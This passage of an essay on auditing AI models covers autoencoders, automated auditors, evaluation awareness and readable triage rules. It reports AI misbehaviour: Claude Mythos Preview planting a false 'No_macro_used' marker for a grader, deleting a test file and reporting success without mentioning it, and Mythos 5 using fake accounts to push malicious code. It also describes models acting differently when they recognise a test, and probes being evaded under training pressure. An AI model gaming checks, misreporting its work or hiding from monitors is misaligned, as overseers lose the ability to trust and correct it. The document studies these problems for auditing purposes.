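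In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the autoencoder on the answer. The resulting descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the fictional documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the target, which had been trained on them. A developer auditing its own model could build an autoencoder the same way.

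The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Earlier auditing agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the fictional documents, and failed with one whose data did not. The method's usefulness may therefore depend on training the autoencoder on text that reveals the fault, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what the fault is.

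The choice of layer also mattered. The successful natural language autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but never the reward model. The researchers also used this depth for Claude Opus 4.6. No earlier study will have located the right layer for an unknown fault in a new model, so an auditor would have to try several.

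A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is a large improvement on 3 percent, but it still means that most audits failed. If each audit had an independent 13 percent chance, ten of them would give about a 75 percent chance of at least one correct report. Somebody would then have to recognise it among the other nine. (The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This is reasonable, but it is the type of evidence the autoencoder provides.)

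Training data was still very useful when auditors searched the right part of it. Auditors with only the first-stage data, which contained the fictional documents, did better than auditors with all the data. The auditors with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that misbehaviour starts there. Those with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once.

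### The same model with different scores

Developers also use automated auditors to measure how badly a model behaves. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much such scores depend on the material the auditor receives. They used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning that a model uses unintended workarounds on coding tasks that cannot be done properly. In some audits, they gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration. In others, it received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract. Three other models judged each audit on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average scores, from about 20 audits each:

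| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 therefore looks almost perfectly behaved in one audit and close to the worst possible in another. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the past records contributed less than one might expect. The abstract probably gave the auditor ideas for scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the records no longer raised the scores, though a set of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. Neither the records nor the codebases had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

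Nobody planted reward hacking in these models, so there is no known answer to show which score is most accurate. A low score may only mean that the auditor didn't produce a scenario that brings out the behaviour. The codebase might have made the scenarios more realistic and so led the targets to behave better, or it might have narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor produced. Slater and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The graphs of an additive model don't have this problem, because everyone who plots the asthma term gets the same result.

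### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main limitation of all these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant it with brief training on a single theme, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily it can be found. The researchers trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right answer 41.1 percent of the time on average. When the researchers trained other models on ordinary answers generated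 by models like these, the new models displayed the quirk about as often, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

Even these figures come from an easier task than a real audit, because the oracle could compare each model with one that lacked the quirk. A developer looking for a fault rarely has a version of the model without it.

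More realistic models are not always harder to read, though. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a simpler method of translating activations into words. The planted behaviour was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The damage from clumsy planting can evidently hide a behaviour as well as expose it. So success rates on planted behaviours are probably too optimistic, but nobody knows by how much.

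Some of the models in *AuditBench* also had a fault that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unintended behaviour. In about 20 percent of them, the target finished its answer and then made up the user's reply. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession, where an average of 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the few that remained were false alarms.

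Like the wrong-language answers, the fault was obvious in the output and came from badly prepared data. The researchers found it by reading transcripts, without looking at activations. The scan flagged other oddities, but none recurred in more than 1 percent of about 17,000 further samples. Sheshadri and colleagues think these may have been random noise. That is plausible, but a rare fault would look much the same.

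## Models that recognise they are being tested

The pneumonia model gave the same output for the same patient whether or not anyone was checking it, because none of its 46 input variables indicated whether it was being audited. A language model's input is text, which often contains clues about why somebody wrote it, so the model can respond differently to the same task in a test and in ordinary use. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves in use but observes it only in tests. Running more tests will not reveal this difference if the model can recognise all of them as tests.

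Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, and the auditor only has to read the transcript. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the auditor has to look for signs of that recognition in the model's activations.

### Signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs with the natural language autoencoder that had helped to explain Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, as in "this is a safety evaluation context", rather than just to the exam-like format of a question. One positive description was enough to flag the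 whole transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent of them.

The researchers applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven that tested alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and nine that tested capability. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of the 16. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts in which Anthropic's staff used the model for ordinary coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

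Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4 percent rate from ordinary coding as a rough noise level, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 14 percent. An evaluation just above the 5 percent line may therefore be no different from ordinary use, which makes the count of 10 out of 16 less reliable than it looks.

### Three checks on the measure

Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers changed things that should make this more or less likely and checked whether their measure rose or fell as expected.

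1. They compared evaluations with real use. Besides the coding transcripts, they included conversations with ordinary users, some of which Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests. Those are a harder comparison because they resemble alignment tests in subject. The rates in real use were low, but not zero.
2. They steered the model. They computed a direction by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt announcing a test. In all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This included two exam-style benchmarks on which the model never mentioned testing.
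3. They made the prompts more realistic. Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations, turning, for example, a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who wanted to know which compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed level in all 11, although several of the falls were small enough to be noise.

The steering check is probably the least informative. Adding a direction for "test" puts that content into the activation, and a verbalizer might report it even if the model didn't use it. Rewriting the prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the activations directly. But even a correct description that names a benchmark may mean only that the model recognises the format, which it could do without recognising that it is being tested.

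The checks also establish only a direction, not a size. If signs of awareness appear at random in a share q of a response's tokens, the chance of flagging the transcript is

1 − (1 − q)^50

With q at 1 percent, the score is about 39 percent. The same model would have scored 10 percent if the researchers had sampled 10 tokens instead of 50, and 99 percent if they had sampled 500. A score of 39 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model was 39 percent sure, or that it recognised 39 percent of the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing one evaluation or condition with another.

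The measure was clearly too low on one evaluation, where the model openly mentioned a test more often than the measure detected one. In this evaluation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, and evaluators check whether it will resort to blackmail. In one transcript, however, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, while a description of its activations included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

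Part of the reason is sampling. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and if a remark about testing takes up 1 percent of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will not include any of it about 60 percent of the time. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test either. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

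### A false marker for a presumed grader

Claude Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. During its training, Anthropic instructed it to complete a task without macros (short programs that automate steps in an application), Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable called No_macro_used, set to "True", which it never used.

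The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions at the variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Others included guesses about what the grader would check. A careful reader could have spotted the false marker from the script alone, since it also contained the macros. The activations mainly added evidence about the marker's purpose.

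In a second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting was different from modifying, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of about 10 percent of the tokens referred to a grader, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". This is less surprising than the first case, because the instructions had told the model how it would be rewarded. A sparse autoencoder also showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain one. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have inferred a grader from the situation.

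Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader caused either action, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, while a line in its instructions offered a reward for even ones. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, as they had done with the rabbit and the mouse. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when steered in a random direction, so the description had captured something that affected the answer. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

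### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test is a problem for an auditor only if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic checked how often Mythos Preview recognised a test in its automated audits, excluding scenarios that mention evaluation. It found signs of awareness, which the model mostly left unstated, in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions, it found signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent. Anthropic cautions that the rate of false alarms could be higher in real situations with higher stakes, which look more like the audit scenarios.

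The rate was highest in scenarios about shutdown, agents with a lot of freedom in high-stakes settings, and agents that discover evidence of wrongdoing. These are some of the situations where an auditor most needs a realistic answer. The model's alignment scores in these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere.

Anthropic also suppressed the awareness in an earlier version of the model, using three directions for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it steered with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to do harm increased the most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of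 10 for it. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model behaved better on average than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

This suggests that awareness made Mythos Preview look somewhat, but not drastically, safer than it was. The result depends on the three suppressed directions capturing most of the model's awareness, which is uncertain. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from a similar contrast between prompts, and the probe's readings agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. If the three directions missed much of the awareness, the true effect could be larger.

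Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and uses a different method.

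cheema's main complaint is that the system card hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour. That is a serious omission, since by the score's own definition the model's awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of the transcripts. A choice to be more careful and a choice to play along with an obviously artificial scenario would both count, yet they have opposite implications for how the model will behave in use.

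A small experiment suggests how much recognising a test could change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.) The added line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

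Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of attempts across a set of such traps, a third of the rate of the next best model. This low rate is weak evidence of honesty, because it cheated too on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a loophole. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the large effect comes from one task, chosen because the added line had seemed the most telling of several changes in earlier tests. Still, the work shows how a model could score well on traps by learning to spot them.

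It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone why a model behaved well in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to try to get malicious code past a real developer. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognised that they were being evaluated.

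### Training against the detector

If a model can behave well because it recognises a test, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence, and being able to read the model's activations becomes more useful. It is easier to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model may work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model could lie.

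But a reading method also loses its value if training rewards the model for looking harmless to it. Suppose an auditor's probe computes u·h, and a harmful plan adds a vector p to the activation h, which changes the reading by u·p. If the developer penalises high readings during training, the network can lower the penalty by dropping the plan, which removes p, or by representing the plan in a direction perpendicular to u, which makes u·p zero. Later layers can still use a plan represented this way by reading along another direction. Both changes lower the penalty equally, so if the plan helps the model earn reward on its tasks, training will favour keeping it.

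The asthma graph did not have this weakness. Flattening it would have changed how the model treated asthma, unless the effect was moved into other variables, which also had graphs.

Anthropic states that it never used the activations of latents as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. It did monitor them during training, and sometimes fixed problems this revealed. In one case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Fixing such a bug removes the reason for the behaviour without training the model to suppress the latent. The risk would be greater if a developer kept adjusting the training until the warning latents stopped activating, because the model that finally passed might be one that misbehaves without activating them. This selection effect is much weaker than the effect of a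 penalty applied at every training step, but it grows with the number of attempts.

Auditors also read the model's written reasoning, and its separation from training has already failed at times. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz highlights a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report that describes how training exposed written reasoning to pressure from graders. A model under such pressure can learn to write reasoning that graders like. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists probes that models learn to evade among the weaknesses of current tools.

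### Changes after the audit

A simpler reason an audit of a language model may not apply to the model in use is that deployment changes the model's inputs. The pneumonia model was a fixed set of terms, and a hospital could have installed the exact file the doctors had read. But a company that deploys a language model adds its own instructions, connects the model to tools, and lets it read documents no auditor has seen. These all change the activations, even if the weights stay the same.

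The weights change too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Its studies of Mythos Preview's activations used various early versions, and it warns that the behaviours it found may not fully represent the final version that customers received.

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how much a single update can change a model's behaviour. After the update, GPT-4o flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Within a few days of the release, OpenAI rewrote the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. Any audit from March 2025 would have described a different model from the one most users had after the update.

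Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Repeating an audit after each update is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the update can introduce a fault that the old tests do not cover. With an additive model, an auditor could overlay the old and new graphs and see every term that had changed.

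### What METR could and could not confirm

The most direct outside judgement of this kind of evidence concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In its main argument about misalignment, the report claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Of these, the alignment assessment is the most weakened by evaluation awareness, and the report lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

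METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

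They did not think the evidence could establish more than this. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they did not examine the models themselves. For an earlier review in March, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had received other material besides the unredacted report. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

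Anthropic had also become less confident. In its September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations.

A doctor could read every term in the pneumonia model before approving it. METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models cannot yet do. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 twenty days after the review.

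## Keeping the clinical decision in rules people can read

A developer who cannot fully inspect a language model can still limit what it decides. In several medical systems from 2026, the model turns free text into a short list of named findings, and readable rules turn those findings into a decision.

### One message, step by step

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service for families in India, mostly about pregnancy and newborn care. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month and must quickly spot the emergencies. At first, a language model used a list of danger signs to decide which messages were urgent. To analyse the model's mistakes, staff had to read its written reasoning one message at a time.

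*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, TRACE. Clinicians wrote a vocabulary that maps 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms, and 231 rules that define an emergency. In 141 of the rules, a single symptom, such as a seizure, is enough. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context.

Suppose a woman in her eighth month of pregnancy writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which is Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving".

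1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, translates the message into English.
2. The same model compares the translation with the vocabulary. It returns the symptom "reduced fetal movement", any context in the message, and a short rationale.
3. The rule engine, an ordinary program, combines the symptom with the woman's records, which show that she is in her third trimester. Under the rules, reduced movement is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, so the engine flags the message.
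4. A nurse sees the flag and can overrule it.

TRACE's rule engine receives only the extracted symptoms, the context and the patient's records. In the model with a built-in layer of named concepts, by contrast, information could apparently bypass that layer.

Nobody fitted the rules to patients' outcomes, so they also can't contain a pattern like the asthma rule unless a clinician believes it. A doctor could read all 231 rules in under four hours, at a minute each.

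### Better rules or a better decider?

Jagga and colleagues tested four systems on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. Besides precision (how many of the flags were right) and recall (how many of the emergencies were caught), they report F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The last two columns are counts worked out from the published rates.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
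|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides from danger signs | 0.654 | 0.565 | 0.606 | 64 | 44 |
| Model decides from the clinicians' rules | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.689 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE without context from the message | 0.626 | 0.810 | 0.706 | 28 | 71 |
| TRACE | 0.620 | 0.810 | 0.702 | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. When the language model still made the decision but had the clinicians' rules in its prompt, it missed 40 fewer emergencies. Moving the decision to the rule engine added four misses and removed 14 false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. The reason to use the rule engine is therefore that people can audit it, though it costs about one and a half times as much per message.

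TRACE still missed 19 percent of the emergencies. The task is hard for people too, since two clinicians who labelled the messages independently disagreed on 17 percent of them. (The senior clinician's label counted as correct.)

TRACE went into use in June 2026 and has since flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8 percent of those flags as false alarms, compared with 38 percent in the test. The test messages may have been harder than everyday ones, but busy nurses may also leave some false alarms uncorrected.

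Other studies report larger gains from rule engines. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, gave small language models the same guidelines that their rule engine applied. On one benchmark, the system with the engine reached the guideline's conclusion in 96 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the best method in which the model applied the guideline itself. On another benchmark, the two scored almost the same. Larger models might make fewer mistakes when applying the rules themselves.

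Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a similar system for telephone triage. The model answers a guideline's questions, and the most urgent question answered "yes" determines the advice. The system was right in 95 percent of 566 invented cases, while the same model without the guideline was right in 47 percent. The cases gave the system with the guideline an advantage, because the guideline's publisher wrote each case to test one of its questions.

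### Finding the step that failed

When TRACE makes a mistake, a reviewer can go through its steps in order. If the English text doesn't match the original, the fault is in the translation. If the text mentions a symptom that the model did not return, either the model overlooked it or the vocabulary has no entry for it. If the symptoms and context are right but the verdict is wrong, the fault is in a rule. Jagga and colleagues give four examples:

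| Message | What happened | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman has a blood pressure of 167 | The model extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Missed emergency | Widen the rule |
| A pregnancy has passed its due date | The vocabulary had no such symptom | Missed emergency | Add a symptom and a rule |
| A woman asks what to do if her unborn baby has swollen lungs | The model extracted breathing difficulty, as if the mother had it | False alarm | Improve the extraction |
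| Bleeding continues a month after a caesarean | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | False alarm | Narrow the rule |

Clinicians can fix the rules themselves, and they have added 48 since the launch. A new rule affects only patients who match its conditions, so adding one is as local a change as editing the asthma term. A new rule can still cause false alarms, but the team could check for these by running it on symptoms already extracted from past messages, without rerunning the language model.

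Adding a symptom can have wider effects. The language model reads the vocabulary, so a new entry could change what it extracts from unrelated messages. The team would need to test the extraction again after each addition.

Errors can sometimes be traced without rules. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision agent that gives a probability for every option at each step. The agent correctly diagnosed 86.5 percent of 546 emergency admissions. In four cases it was confident but wrong, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. This helps a reviewer find the misleading evidence, but it doesn't give a doctor a rule to correct.

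### What the rules cannot see

If the model fails to extract a symptom, no rule can respond to it. The record then looks the same as if the patient had never had the symptom, and someone would have to check the original message to find the omission. Jagga and colleagues do not report how many of the 28 missed emergencies came from failed extractions.

The cancer-staging results of Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's reading of patient records can be the weaker part of such a system. Their rules calculate a lung cancer's stage from details that the model extracts from the patient's record. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the combined system got the exact stage right in only 30 to 32 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent or less when the model did the staging itself. Since a program applied the rules, the model had probably misread many of the records.

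A harmful pattern could also go unnoticed in the extraction step. If the model recognised breathing difficulty less reliably in Punjabi than in Telugu, Punjabi-speaking patients would be less safe even though every rule looked sensible. TRACE caught a smaller share of emergencies in Punjabi (8 of 11) than in Telugu (20 of 23), although these numbers are too small to establish a real difference. To find such a pattern, an auditor would have to test the model on many messages with known symptoms, as with any other language model.

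Missing information causes a related problem. The telephone system treats anything missing from the nurse's note as false, so if the nurse doesn't record a caller's chest pain, the caller gets the same advice as someone without it. TRACE also doesn't ask for missing details, though Noora Health trains its nurses to ask.

### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules takes clinicians a lot of time. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have a language model write them instead. Their method works on tables of named variables:

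1. A program summarises how each variable relates to the outcome in the training data.
2. Separately, the language model writes down what it knows about each variable's medical meaning and suggests thresholds.
3. The model combines both into a short Python program, with a comment explaining each branch.
4. The model sees some of the training cases that the program got wrong and makes a small change, such as adjusting one or two thresholds. This step repeats.
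5. The researchers keep the version that does best on separate validation data.

After that, the Python program makes every prediction without the language model. Xu and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on two tasks: predicting depression from blood measurements and predicting an outcome in intensive care. Half of the test patients had the outcome, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. These are some of the accuracies:

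| Task and number of training patients | Rules by language model | Additive model | Rule list (CORELS) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 10 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 52.9% |
| Depression, 3,000 | 56.1% | 65.2% | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Intensive care, 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| Intensive care, 3,000 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

The language model's medical knowledge helped in intensive care when there were only ten patients to learn from. With 3,000 patients, the additive model (the same type as the later pneumonia model) was more accurate on both tasks and just as open to inspection.

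Xu and colleagues emphasise F1, which makes their method look better. On the depression task, their rules had an F1 between 0.587 and 0.623 across six training-set sizes, below the 0.667 that a program would score by predicting that everyone in this test had the outcome.

Their method also held up better when one outcome was up to fifty times as common as the other in the training data. Most competing methods then predicted the common outcome for almost everyone. However, the researchers kept these methods' cut-off at a probability of 0.5, and changing it might have solved much of the problem.

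This method could reproduce the asthma rule. The model's medical notes would probably describe asthma as a danger, but the training data would show fewer deaths among asthma patients. Each round of corrections uses the recorded outcomes, so it would favor a rule that lowers these patients' predicted risk. The comment beside the rule might give a plausible medical reason, but the software does not check whether the reason is true. A doctor could still find the rule by reading the program. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that readable rules are not necessarily safe or causally valid.

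### Should a readable model be required?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that important decisions should rest on models people can read. Rudin writes that these models are often not significantly less accurate than others when the data consist of meaningful, named variables, contrary to what many developers assume. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

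Rudin also rejects using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and one that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent of the time. Complicated models are also easier to use incorrectly. The COMPAS score needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

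Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, but thinks a flawed decision is worse.

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about tested accuracy than about explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is readable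 means accepting missed diagnoses and avoidable deaths.

London also sees the asthma error as an example of a general problem, because every patient's outcome depends on treatment that the data left out. The remedy is to use a model only for the specific decision people have tested it on. Reading the model may even mislead doctors, if a plausible correlation makes them falsely confident that they have found a cause.

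London is right that nobody had to read the model to know of this general danger. But by reading it, the pneumonia researchers learned which patients were at risk, which they could not have learned from the test data. A trial of the model's actual decisions might have revealed the problem, but only after sending some asthma patients home. The comparison with drugs is also weaker for language models, because developers keep updating them, while a drug's composition stays the same after its trial.

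The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy. In the Noora Health test, moving the decision into readable rules caused no measurable loss, so the change is compatible with both positions. Noora Health also plans a randomised trial of its whole chatbot service, the kind of evidence London asks for.

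Accuracy and readability do conflict when the opaque model is clearly better, as it may be for reading X-rays. Even then, an accurate prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together.

### Where this design works

Rules suit a task with a limited set of relevant facts, a short list of possible actions and agreement on which facts lead to which action. Emergency triage, cancer staging and checking whether a patient qualifies for a treatment come close to this. X-rays are harder because, although a program could apply rules to "fluid around the lung", a network would first have to recognise the fluid, and it could rely on a mark left by the scanner to do so.

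Even at Noora Health, the rules determine only whether a message is an emergency. Nurses write the replies, because no list could cover every question a new parent might ask or every useful answer.

A general assistant has the same problem with everything it does. It may have to repair a program, summarise a contract or comfort someone who can't sleep. Nobody can write down in advance all the facts that might matter to these tasks, or all the acceptable responses. If the developer reduced each request to a fixed vocabulary, the assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

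Rules can still control particular actions, for example by requiring a person's approval before an assistant deletes a file or sends a payment. But someone has to anticipate each action. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to modify test files, and it deleted one instead. A program that blocked only edits to those files would have allowed the deletion.
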